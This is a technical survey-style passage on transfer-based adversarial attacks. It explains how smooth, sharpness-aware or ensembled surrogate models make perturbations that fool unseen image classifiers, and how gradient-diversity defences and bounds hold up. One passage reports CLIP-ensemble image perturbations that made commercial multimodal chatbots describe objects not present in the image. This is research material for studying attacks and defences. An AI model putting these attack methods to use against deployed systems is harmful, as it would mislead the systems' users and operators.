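In the example, the steepest slope within r = 0.3 of the input is 3.2, so the boundary must be at least 0.96/3.2 = 0.3 away. The bound can never exceed r, because the model may be steeper further out. A larger radius does not necessarily improve the bound, since with r = 0.5 the steepest slope is 4.8 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.96/4.8 = 0.2.

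Finding the largest gradient takes the most computation, since a neural network generally has no simple formula for it. CLEVER, a method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), computes gradients at many random points within the radius and fits an extreme-value distribution to estimate the maximum. The result is therefore only an estimate of the bound. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites a critique by Goodfellow for this weakness. In the example with r = 0.5, if the sampling found a maximum slope of 2 instead of 4.8, the estimated safe distance would be 0.48, which is beyond the real boundary.

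Sampling gradients can also miss vulnerabilities hidden by gradient masking. If a defence rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the method would return the full radius as safe even if a single jump in brightness changed the label. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) adapts the method to networks with such non-differentiable input transformations.

Evaluators can also search for the smallest perturbation budget at which an attack succeeds. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, do this with AutoAttack and bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval between a budget that fails and one that works. Ten halvings narrow the interval about a thousandfold, but each requires another attack on the same image. On 388 clothing images that all their models classified correctly, the median perturbation needed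 to fool kernel logistic regression without adversarial training was larger than that needed to fool an adversarially trained neural network.

Such a search gives an upper limit on the distance, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The original study of defensive distillation correctly defined robustness as the average smallest perturbation that changes the label, but measured it with an attack that distillation had disabled. The measured average for handwritten digits rose from 1.55% to 14.08% of the pixels, mostly because the attack had become worse at finding small perturbations.

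## Why do smoother surrogates attack better, and when does smoothing stop helping?

Smoother surrogates attack better mainly because their input gradients are closer to those of other models and change less as the attack moves away from the original input. Smoothing stops helping when the training that produces it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's. Strong adversarial training does this when the target is an ordinary model, and it reduces transfer most when the attack budget is small.

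### How an irregular loss can trap an attack

Loss variability is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when its training set changes:

V(x, y) = average of ℓ² − (average of ℓ)²

Here ℓ is the loss at x, and Demontis and colleagues estimate the averages from ten training sets. For example, if half of the surrogates have a loss of −3 at some input and half have a loss of −1, V is 5 − 4 = 1.

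The proposed explanation is that attacks on weakly regularized surrogates transfer poorly because they get stuck in local optima. A weakly regularized nonlinear model can fit individual training examples closely, which gives its loss many small peaks. A gradient attack climbs until the loss stops rising, so it may stop at a small peak near the original input. The surrogate mislabels the input there, but a target trained on other examples has its peaks elsewhere, even if it uses the same algorithm and settings. A strongly regularized surrogate has fewer peaks, so the attack climbs further, into a region that other models are also likely to mislabel.

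Demontis and colleagues reduce the risk of such traps by attacking nonlinear surrogates from two starting points: the original input and a random example of the opposite class that is moved into the region the budget permits.

V is only an indirect sign of a trap, because it measures how much the height of the loss varies, while an attack depends on the shape of the loss. If a new training sample added the same constant to the loss everywhere, V would be positive but every attack would stay the same. Like gradient size, V depends on the scale of the scores. The study also averages V over unmodified test inputs, while a trap lies somewhere along the attack's path.

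### High- and low-complexity surrogates on the digits

The table gives each surrogate's transfer rate at an l2 budget of 2, averaged over all twelve digit classifiers, including the random forests. The alignment column averages over the ten targets that have gradients. Each cell lists the value for the high-complexity surrogate first and the low-complexity one second.

| Surrogate | Mean alignment | Transfer, all surrogate data | Transfer, a fifth of the data |
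|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.25, 0.60 | 22%, 69% | 41%, 64% |
| Logistic regression | 0.33, 0.46 | 31%, 51% | 51%, 57% |
| Ridge classifier | 0.21, 0.38 | 21%, 43% | 18%, 39% |
| RBF SVM | 0.50, 0.59 | 57%, 68% | 57%, 64% |
| Neural network | 0.50, 0.57 | 56%, 66% | 55%, 58% |

The low-complexity surrogate did better in every model family, with either amount of data. It also did better on the Android malware, where, with a budget of 30 features, the evasion rate was 62% for the low-complexity linear SVM and 43% for the high-complexity one.

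Local optima cannot explain the largest differences in the table, which are for linear surrogates. The loss −y·f(x) of a linear surrogate is linear in x, so the attack cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The gaps are 47, 20 and 22 percentage points for the three linear families, compared with 11 and 10 for the two nonlinear ones.

Alignment explains these results better. Ranking all ten surrogates by mean alignment gives the same order as ranking them by transfer rate with all the data. For linear models, V and alignment partly measure the same thing, because V is the variance of w·x + b and so reflects the sampling noise in the weights that makes two surrogates' gradients differ. Traps may still contribute to the gaps for RBF SVMs and neural networks, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of alignment.

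For poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data instead of test inputs, the best surrogates generally match the target's complexity.

### Why less data helped the weakly regularized SVM

The high-complexity linear SVM's transfer rate rose from 22% to 41% when it was trained on a fifth of the surrogate data. Both logistic surrogates also improved, while the other seven stayed the same or got worse. Demontis and colleagues do not explain this, but the reason may be how these algorithms balance error against weight size.

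C multiplies a sum of losses over the training examples, so cutting them from 5,900 to 1,180 makes the penalty on large weights count about five times as much. In this respect, C = 100 on the small sample is equivalent to C = 20 on the full one. The small sample also contains fewer ambiguous digits. Tanay and Griffin's account of SVMs implies that a weakly regularized SVM tilts its boundary to fit such examples, which moves its gradient away from those of other models.

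The ridge classifier's penalty also counts for more on a small sample, but the high-complexity version's transfer rate fell from 21% to 18%. Least squares fits all the images instead of concentrating on the difficult ones, so the classifier's main problem is probably noise in the weights, which more data reduces. Training the SVM on a fifth of the data with C = 500 would test the penalty's effect directly, because it restores the original balance. If the transfer rate fell back towards 22%, the penalty would be the main cause.

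The effect does not extend to the malware detectors, where the high-complexity SVM's transfer rate was 46% with a fifth of the data and 43% with all of it.

### Mild and strong adversarial training

Neural networks allow a more direct test of smoothness. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over images. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, so a smaller value means a smoother model.

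Curvature limits how far an attacker can rely on a gradient. Over a short step, the gradient changes by at most about the curvature times the step length. For a gradient of length 1, a step of length 0.5 can turn the gradient by at most about 14 degrees if the curvature is 0.5, but can reverse it if the curvature is 4.

Adversarial training lowers curvature. If the loss has a local minimum at a training image, the input gradient there is zero, and the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × ε². Training against such perturbations therefore penalizes curvature, and does so more strongly when ε is larger. Few images lie exactly at such a minimum, but the experiments confirmed the effect.

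Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with a range of l2 budgets. As the budget grew from zero, curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets fell gradually throughout. Transfer rose at first and then declined. They conclude that a small budget makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of alignment, but that increasing it further reduces alignment more and adds almost no smoothness.

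The same pattern appeared in attacks on three commercial image-recognition services. The surrogates were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows success rates against Alibaba Cloud for two l-infinity attack budgets.

| Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Mild training (l2 budget 1) | Strong training (l2 budget 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
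| 16/255 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

The strongly trained surrogate did worse than an ordinary one at the smaller attack budget but better at the larger one. Against Amazon's and Baidu's services, it also did worse at 8/255, but at 16/255 it did slightly better against Amazon's and about equally well against Baidu's.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to a difference in training data, since an adversarially trained surrogate learns from altered images and the target learned from normal ones. To test this, they trained surrogates on data altered in other ways, including mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. Alignment between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG16 target fell from 0.141 to 0.035 with mixup and 0.047 with label smoothing.

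Label smoothing made the surrogates smoother, but their attacks transferred less often. With a budget of 8/255, success against a ResNet-50 fell from 79.9% to about 50%. Smoothness evidently cannot make up for a large loss of alignment. These experiments show that altered training data can reduce alignment, but they do not establish that adversarial training reduces it in this way, since adversarial training might also change which features a model can use.

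### Sharpness-aware minimization and Jacobian regularization

An attacker can make a surrogate smoother without altering its training data. Jacobian regularization (JR) adds a penalty to the training loss:

training loss + λ × ‖J(x)‖

J(x) is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input feature, and ‖J(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. λ controls the strength of the penalty. Penalizing large derivatives makes the scores, and therefore the loss, change more slowly as the input changes.

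Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) works on the network's weights instead of its input. It looks for weights θ whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by minimizing

the largest training loss at any weights within distance ρ of θ

Finding the exact maximum of the loss within a distance ρ of the current weights would take too long, so each training step approximates it. The step moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This requires twice as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

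Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods and compared the results with ordinary training. They count a transfer as successful only if both models label the original image correctly and both mislabel the altered one.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target, 4/255 | ImageNette, VGG16 target, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 28.7% |
| JR | 74.2% | 68.5% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 58.7% |
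| SAM and JR | 83.1% | 76.6% |

Smoothness alone does not determine transfer. JR produced smoother networks than SAM did, especially on CIFAR-10, yet SAM had the higher success rate there in 11 of 12 combinations of target and budget. On ImageNette, JR had the higher rate in all 12.

Alignment helps explain the CIFAR-10 results. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the ResNet-18 surrogate and the VGG16 target was 0.141 with ordinary training, 0.185 with JR, 0.196 with SAM and 0.219 with both. Penalizing the length of the loss gradient itself also made networks much smoother, but the cosine was still only 0.139. SAM beat this method in 11 of the 12 combinations too.

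It is uncertain why SAM improves alignment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it trains a single network to behave like an average over many nearby ones, so its gradient depends less on the peculiarities of any one network, but they describe this as speculation.

### How the attack budget changes what matters

Zhang and colleagues also correlated the properties of their CIFAR-10 surrogates with success against each target. These are the results for the ResNet-50:

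| Property | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the target | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Smoothness of the surrogate | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of the surrogate | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.26 |

A regression on alignment and smoothness explains 88–91% of the variation in transfer success. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate raises this to 89–94%.

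The shift from alignment towards smoothness makes sense, because a larger attack moves further from the original image, and good alignment at that image is of little use if the surrogate's gradient soon changes direction. But the shift is weaker on ImageNette, where alignment's correlation hardly fell for three of the four targets, going from 0.86 to 0.85 for DenseNet-121, for example.

The researchers deliberately chose accurate models, so accuracy hardly varied and could explain little of the difference in attack success. Its low correlations therefore don't show that a poor classifier would make a good surrogate. Even among these accurate models, though, the most accurate were not the best surrogates. Strong mixup raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 96.1% but cut attack success against the ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 31.3% at 8/255.

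Vision transformers, a type of image classifier, gave a similar result. Across six targets, attacks from a SAM-trained transformer had success rates 11 to 32 percentage points higher than attacks from the standard version, even though the SAM-trained model was less accurate (80.2% versus 84.5%). This comparison isolates the effect of SAM less well, because the standard version was also trained on additional data and with mixup.

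### Three kinds of flatness

Researchers use "flat" for three different properties, and a surrogate or an attack can have one without the others.

A trained network is flat in weight space if its training loss changes little when its weights change and the images stay fixed. SAM aims for this flatness.

A network is smooth in input space if its input gradient changes little when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. JR aims for this kind of smoothness. Zhang and colleagues found that methods acting on the weights also made networks smoother in input space, but less than methods acting on the input did.

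The surrogate's loss is flat at the attack point if it is high for the final altered image and stays high for all nearby images. The attack then does not depend on a narrow peak. An attack can search for such a point on any surrogate. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) does so by maximizing the lowest loss in a small region around the altered image.

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested whether the benefits of SAM and RAP overlap, using ResNet-50 surrogates for ImageNet, ten targets and a budget of 4/255. The average success rate was 17.8% with neither method, 26.2% with RAP, 48.8% with SAM and 56.2% with both. RAP added almost as much with SAM (7.4 points) as without it (8.4 points), so the two methods probably address different problems.

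### Why early stopping helps

An attacker can also improve a surrogate by ending its training early. Gubri and colleagues found evidence against a common explanation for this, that networks first learn robust features, which small perturbations cannot disrupt, and later learn fragile ones that transfer less well. They trained surrogates on versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust or mostly fragile features. Attacks from both became more transferable and then less so, at about the same times. If the explanation were right, the surrogate with robust features should have become steadily worse during training and the other one better.

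They found a closer link with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate to a tenth after 50 passes and again after 100. For each of the ten targets, the best surrogate came from between passes 51 and 55. The average success rate was 67.7% at the best point and 56.6% at the end of training. Sharpness in weight space, the opposite of flatness, dropped abruptly at each learning-rate cut and then slowly rose.

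Moving the learning rate cut to a different time moved the peak in transfer with it, and a constant learning rate produced no peak. This is good evidence that the cut causes the peak, but weaker evidence that flatness does, because lowering the learning rate also changes other aspects of training.

SAM is a more direct test because it targets flatness. With the usual neighbourhood size, ρ = 0.05, it raised average success on CIFAR-10 to 77.3% without early stopping, and increasing ρ to 0.3 raised it to 85.5%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with such a large ρ was less accurate than one trained ordinarily (67.9% versus 69.8%), so better classification does not explain the improvement in transfer.

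### Does flatness guarantee transfer?

Gubri and colleagues conclude that a surrogate's sharpness is closely tied to transfer. Zhang and colleagues object that a flat region is not necessarily good for transfer. They took a SAM-trained surrogate, continued training it by ordinary gradient descent at a high learning rate, and jointly attacked the models saved along the way. Earlier work had recommended this procedure for reaching a wide, flat region, but the success rate against a ResNet-50 fell from 76.8% to 70.8% at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

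Gubri and colleagues' own results contain a similar exception. Averaging a network's weights over the last quarter of training, a known way to find flatter solutions, raised attack success on CIFAR-10 from 56.1% to 60.3%, while early stopping reached 70.2%.

Weight-space flatness also cannot guarantee transfer because it can change without affecting attacks. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling the weights and constants of one layer and halving the weights of the next leaves every output, and therefore every attack, the same. However, it generally changes the network's sharpness in weight space. Flatness can therefore indicate a good surrogate only when the networks being compared were trained in similar ways.

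Not every kind of regularization helps, either. Gubri and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 surrogates worked best with the same weight decay as the targets and that stronger weight decay reduced transfer. In the digit experiments, which compared only no weight decay with a value of 0.01, the neural network with weight decay was the better surrogate, even against a target trained without it. Both findings could hold if weight decay helps only up to a point.

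On this evidence, SAM is a good way to train a surrogate, but an attacker cannot choose between arbitrary surrogates by measuring flatness alone.

### Why studies of robust surrogates disagree

Two recent studies reach opposite conclusions about whether an attacker should use an adversarially trained surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* recommends one when the target is unknown. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker does better when the surrogate and target are either both robust or both ordinary.

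The table compares the targets' average error rates. For Fenaux and colleagues, it shows the robust surrogate that ranked in the middle for white-box robustness.

| Study and images | Attack budget | Surrogate | Error of ordinary targets | Error of robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 16/255 | Ordinary | 67.1% | 51.9% |
| | | Robust | 73.4% | 86.8% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | Ordinary | 57.4% | 30.0% |
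| | | Robust | 32.4% | 32.6% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| | | Robust | 26.8% | 21.3% |

These rates include images that the targets mislabel without any attack. In Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary targets already mislabeled 24.2% of images and robust targets 28.3%, so the robust surrogate's attacks added only 8.2 and 4.2 percentage points.

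The studies agree that robust targets are easier to fool from a robust surrogate. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained VGG16 succeeded 22.5% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 69.6% of the time with one trained in the same way as the target.

The studies disagree about ordinary targets, probably because their surrogates were trained against perturbations of different sizes relative to the attack. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against changes of up to 2/255, and the attacks crafted on them were eight times as large. Fenaux and colleagues took their robust models from a public leaderboard and attacked them at the leaderboard's perturbation limit, which most of the models were probably trained to resist. A surrogate that resists perturbations of a given size is little help in crafting attacks of that size.

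Zhang and colleagues' tests on commercial services support this explanation. Their strongly trained surrogate, which had an l2 training budget of 5, did worse than an ordinary one at 8/255 but about as well or better at 16/255. For the image size used in both ImageNet studies, changing every colour value by 2/255 gives an l2 length of about 3.0, and changing it by 4/255 gives about 6.1. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were therefore probably closer to mild training, and they were used for the larger attack. Those of Fenaux and colleagues were closer to strong training and were used for an attack of only 4/255, half the size at which Zhang and colleagues' strong surrogate already did worse.

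This conversion is rough, because training against l2 and l-infinity attacks has different effects. The studies also used different models and attack algorithms, and neither varied training strength and attack budget together. Varying both on one set of models would settle the question.

One result from Fenaux and colleagues suggests that robust training, rather than the choice of architecture or data, made attacks from their surrogates transfer poorly to ordinary targets. One of their nine attacks continues to train the surrogate without adversarial examples before using it. When it started from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, this attack caused an error rate of 95.5% on ordinary targets, while none of the other eight exceeded 33%. The researchers suggest that the additional training removed much of the surrogate's robustness.

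Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether the degree of robustness matters when both models are robust. Across ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between white-box robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. They conclude that the degree of robustness is not a significant factor, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

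## Why do several surrogates together attack better than one?

Averaging the input gradients of several surrogates cancels much of what is specific to each one and leaves the directions they have in common, which a target is also more likely to share. The benefit depends on how much the surrogates differ, so adding near-copies of one model helps little. A single smooth surrogate can outperform a large ensemble of poor ones.

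### Averaging losses, scores or gradients

An ensemble attack searches for one perturbation that works on several surrogates. The attacker can average the surrogates' losses, their scores or their gradients. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so averaging losses and averaging gradients give the same attack unless the attacker rescales the gradients first.

Averaging the surrogates' scores is also equivalent to averaging their losses if the loss is −y·f(x), which is linear in the score. With the logistic loss, the two can differ greatly, because the gradient of the average loss weights each surrogate's score gradient by the probability that surrogate gives to the wrong label. Suppose that partway through an attack, one surrogate has a score of 5 on the correct side and another has a score of 1 on the wrong side. The weights are 0.0067 and 0.73, so the next step depends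 almost entirely on the surrogate that already misclassifies the input. Averaging the scores first gives both gradients the same weight.

An attacker can also use a different surrogate at each step. The steps add up to something close to an average, but each needs only one gradient. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tests a compromise, in which each step uses some of four surrogates, against eight targets. The average success rate was 45.2% with all four surrogates at every step and 40.6% with only three. Choosing three of the four afresh at each step also gave 45.2%. Choosing two gave 44.4% and cut the running time from 5.4 minutes to 3.1.

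### Why averaging raises alignment

Suppose that k surrogates have input gradients of length 1, that each has an alignment of R with the target, and that any two have a cosine of c with each other. The dot product of their mean with the target's direction is still R, since it is the average of k values that all equal R. But the mean is shorter than 1. Its squared length is the sum of all k² dot products between the gradients, divided by k². Of these dot products, k equal 1 and the other k(k − 1) equal c, so

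squared length of the mean = (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

Dividing the dot product by the length gives the cosine:

alignment of the ensemble = R / √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

The table shows the result for R = 0.3.

| Surrogates | c = 0.09 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

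When c = 0.2, using ten surrogates instead of one nearly doubles the alignment, and therefore the first-order increase in the target's loss under an l2 budget. When c = 0.8, the surrogates are so similar that using ten increases both only slightly.

There is a limit, R/√c, because averaging removes only the differences between surrogates. Any direction that they all share but the target lacks stays in the mean, however many surrogates the attacker adds. At c = 0.09, which is R², the surrogates share only the target's direction, and averaging enough of them would recover it completely.

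The same formula applies to bagging, which trains models on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. If each of k predictions has variance σ² and any two have correlation c, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)c)/k. Averaging the losses of k surrogates reduces the loss variability V by the same factor, where c is the correlation between any two losses.

The calculation assumes that all surrogates are equally good and have gradients of equal length. Without rescaling, a surrogate whose gradient is ten times as long as the others' would dominate the mean. Adding a poor surrogate can also lower the alignment. If one surrogate has an alignment of 0.6 with the target, another has 0.1, and the cosine between their gradients is 0.2, the pair's alignment is only 0.45. The formula also describes a single small l2 step, so it is only a rough guide to the many-step l-infinity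 attacks in most of the experiments below.

### Combining architectures and sampling weights

Liu and colleagues, who found nearly perpendicular gradients in ImageNet networks, also introduced attacks that use ensembles of architectures as surrogates. Averaging should give the largest relative gain when gradients are this different. If R and c are both 0.03, using four surrogates almost doubles the alignment, to 0.057. Later studies adopted Liu and colleagues' test design, which holds out one architecture as the target and uses the others as surrogates.

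A test of whether ensemble attacks transfer better should leave the target out of the ensemble. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on medical images of 92.3% for an ensemble attack and about 81% for single-surrogate attacks. But its ensemble combines all the models in an architectural family, and the targets come from the same family. The ensemble attack therefore appears to use the target's own gradient, which makes the result weak evidence about transfer.

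An attacker can also build an ensemble from a single architecture. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data but not its weights. The Bayesian posterior distribution describes this uncertainty by giving each possible set of weights a probability based on the data. Gubri and colleagues argue that ordinary training draws weights roughly at random from this distribution, so the attacker should look for a perturbation that works on average across many draws.

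They approximate such draws by training one network with a learning rate that repeatedly jumps up and then falls. Each jump moves the network to a new region of weight space. Near the end of each cycle, the algorithm adds noise to the weights and saves several versions of the network.

On ImageNet, attacks made with 15 versions from five cycles transferred about as well as attacks made with four to six independently trained networks. The versions took 29% to 40% as much computation to train, but needing 15 of them to match about five networks suggests that they were partly redundant. On CIFAR-10, the gains became erratic after six cycles, and the researchers suspect that the versions were correlated there too.

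The next table compares this kind of diversity with architectural diversity. It shows success rates against an EfficientNet-B0 that was not among the surrogates, at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Both rows use the same number of passes through the training data.

| | ResNet-50 only | Four architectures |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network per architecture | 12.8% | 49.7% |
| Nine posterior samples per architecture | 31.1% | 79.4% |

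Both kinds helped, and together they did best. The effect of architecture is harder to interpret because four architectures need four times as much training and four gradients per step. Also, one of the four, MNASNet, is a mobile network like EfficientNet, so some of the gain may come from this single well-matched surrogate.

### Collecting surrogates along one training run

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, collect surrogates with less computation. They continue training an already trained ResNet-50 for ten passes through the data at a constant high learning rate, and save four versions per pass. The attack takes 50 steps and uses one of the 40 versions at each, so it needs about as much computation as attacking a single network.

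They compared this ensemble with several alternatives on 2,000 ImageNet images and eight targets, again with a budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate | Average success | ResNet-50 target | Inception v3 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 23.1% | 45.3% | 5.3% |
| 50 copies of it with random noise in the weights | 31.4% | 60.6% | 6.6% |
| One network with the average weights of the LGV versions | 50.3% | 84.9% | 12.2% |
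| 50 noisy copies of that averaged network | 55.8% | 90.2% | 13.5% |
| The 40 LGV versions | 70.9% | 95.4% | 25.3% |

The 40 versions are weak surrogates individually, generally worse than the network they started from, but used together they succeed three times as often as that network. The averaging formula would predict this if each version had large errors of its own that cancel in the mean, although the study does not report the cosines that would confirm it.

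How the versions differ also matters, and the weight changes that training makes evidently work better than random ones. Gubri and colleagues took the weight differences from a second, independent LGV run and added them to the averaged network from the first. The resulting ensemble's success rate was, on average, 8.6 percentage points higher than that of an ensemble made by adding random noise to the same network.

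### A bound with a term for mismatched models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove an upper limit on how badly an attack can do against unseen targets. They measure failure by a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

failure on targets ≤ worst failure on surrogates near the attack point + mismatch/c₁ + c₂r + sampling error

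The first term is the surrogates' average failure at the worst point in a small region around the altered image, so it favors the same flatness as RAP. The mismatch compares the surrogates with the targets only on altered images that already work on the surrogates, meaning images whose failure on the surrogates is at most r. In its simplest form, it is the largest difference, over these images, between average failure on the targets and on the surrogates. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the trade-off between the middle terms.

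Adding more surrogates of the same kind reduces only the sampling error, not the mismatch. Similarly, the averaging formula has an upper limit that extra surrogates cannot raise.

The bound gives little guidance about actual success rates. An attacker cannot compute the mismatch without knowing the targets, and in its simplest form the bound means little more than that failure on the targets cannot exceed failure on the surrogates by more than the largest possible difference. The sampling error can also be much larger than the loss, which runs from 0 to 1. With 200 surrogates and images of 299 × 299 pixels, it is about 15 if the region around the attack point has the same radius as the budget. A larger region reduces this error but increases the first term.

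Zheng and colleagues use the bound mainly as a reason to vary the surrogates in two ways. Their attack, DRAP, uses five architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, some trained normally and some adversarially. It collects 40 versions of each with an LGV-style procedure, for a total of 200 surrogates. It also seeks flat regions using a separate RAP-style perturbation for each surrogate, whereas the original RAP uses one for all of them.

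At a budget of 4/255, DRAP fooled ordinary convolutional targets 80.3% of the time and ordinary transformer-type targets 42.6%. A basic attack on the five original networks had success rates of 40.4% and 13.1%. But SIA, an attack that randomly transforms different parts of the image, beat DRAP using only those five networks, at 82.9% and 49.2%. DRAP did better on an adversarially trained WideResNet, at 34.3% against SIA's 23.1%. Since DRAP changes both the surrogates and the search method, these comparisons do not show how much the extra surrogates contributed.

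### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested ensembles of 1 to 64 ImageNet classifiers, doubling the number each time and choosing the members at random. The attack had to make seven other classifiers give a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" or "ship", which is harder than causing any error. With a budget of 8/255, the results fitted

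success rate = α log k + C

where α and C depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points, and the gains had not levelled off at 64 surrogates. The trend also held for adversarially trained targets and for targets protected by purifiers such as DiffPure.

The logarithmic trend cannot continue indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100%. When any wrong label counted as success, the rate quickly reached 100% at larger budgets, so the researchers had to lower the budget to 2/255 to see the trend. Levelling off near 100% does not show that additional surrogates have stopped improving the perturbation, because the success rate has little or no room left to rise.

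The averaging formula may explain why adding surrogates keeps helping for so long. The surrogates' individual differences and their common direction contribute equally to the mean's squared length when k = (1 − c)/c. This happens at 4 surrogates for c = 0.2 but at about 32 for c = 0.03, a value in the range that the 2016 study measured between ImageNet networks. Another possible explanation is that a larger random ensemble is more likely to include at least one network that closely resembles the target.

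Plain averaging worked less well than methods that encourage the surrogates' gradients to agree. The researchers attribute this to conflict between the gradients, which shrank their average towards zero as more models were added. Some shrinkage is expected, because the mean of 30 perpendicular unit gradients has a length of only 0.18. Shrinkage alone should not stall the attack, since MI-FGSM, the plain method they tested, uses only the signs of the gradient's entries and takes steps of fixed size. Its success rate still rose with the number of surrogates.

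The study also used 12 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, as surrogates to attack commercial chatbots from 2024 that accept images. At a budget of 16/255, attempts to make the chatbot mention a cat that was not in the original image succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and 91% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a car, the rates were 52% and 42%, so even a strong ensemble's success can depend heavily on the attacker's target label.

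### When one surrogate beats an ensemble

In the LGV experiments, the single network with averaged weights beat the 50 noisy copies of the ordinary network on all eight targets, with an average success rate of 50.3% against 31.4%. Its loss was also much flatter in weight space. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' SAM-trained surrogate did better alone than a group of models saved while training it further without SAM.

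The digit experiments suggest that it would take roughly 17 high-complexity linear SVMs to match one low-complexity SVM as a surrogate. Two high-complexity SVMs trained on different images have an alignment of 0.14. With R = c = 0.14, the formula gives ten of them an alignment of 0.29 with another SVM of the same kind, whereas one low-complexity SVM reaches 0.32. If each of the 17 trained on its own 5,900 images, they would need about 100,000 images, more than the whole MNIST collection contains. Training them all on the same images would not help, because they would end up with the same weights.

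An attacker can combine smoothness with averaging. Adding noisy copies of LGV's averaged network raised the attack's success rate from 50.3% to 55.8%, and using the 40 different versions of the network raised it to 70.9%.

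## Does low gradient alignment guarantee that attacks will not transfer?

Attacks can still transfer between models with low gradient alignment. Two models can have perpendicular input gradients almost everywhere and still be fooled by the same perturbation if those gradients change direction quickly. Low alignment reliably limits transfer only when the models are also smooth and have small gradients. Most defences that train an ensemble for diverse gradients have proved weaker than they appeared in their first tests, partly because common attacks follow an average of the members' gradients, which works poorly when those gradients point in different directions.

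### Ensembles trained to disagree

An attacker averages surrogates to find the weaknesses they share. A defender can instead train an ensemble whose members share as few weaknesses as possible, and average their outputs. If no single perturbation fools many members, the ensemble should usually still predict the correct label.

Three early defences take different approaches to this. GAL, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2019, adds a penalty on the cosine between the members' input gradients to the training loss. ADP, from Pang and colleagues in the same year, trains the members to spread probability differently over the wrong classes. *DVERGE* (2020) trains each member on adversarial examples computed on the others.

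If an ensemble's M members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a perturbation along the mean gradient has a cosine of 1/√M with each member's gradient, which is 0.58 for three members and 0.35 for eight. Under the first-order formula, an attacker with an l2 budget therefore needs a perturbation about 1.7 times as large to fool all three members as to fool one, and about 2.8 times as large to fool all eight.

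Under an l-infinity budget, perpendicular gradients may give no protection against transfer. If one member's gradient is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), the perturbation (ε, ε) raises both losses by ε, as much as a separate white-box attack on each would. Most of the experiments below use l-infinity budgets.

### The TRS bounds

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, derive limits on transfer between two models, F and G, for attacks with an l2 budget that aim at a chosen wrong label. They count a transfer only if both models label the original input correctly and both give the altered input the chosen label. They call a model β-smooth if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂ and every label,

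‖gradient at x₁ − gradient at x₂‖ ≤ β ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A smaller β means a smoother model, and a loss that is linear in the input has β = 0.

Their upper bound is

transfer probability ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²)

- ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs with the true labels.
- ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model has for the chosen wrong label on any unaltered input.
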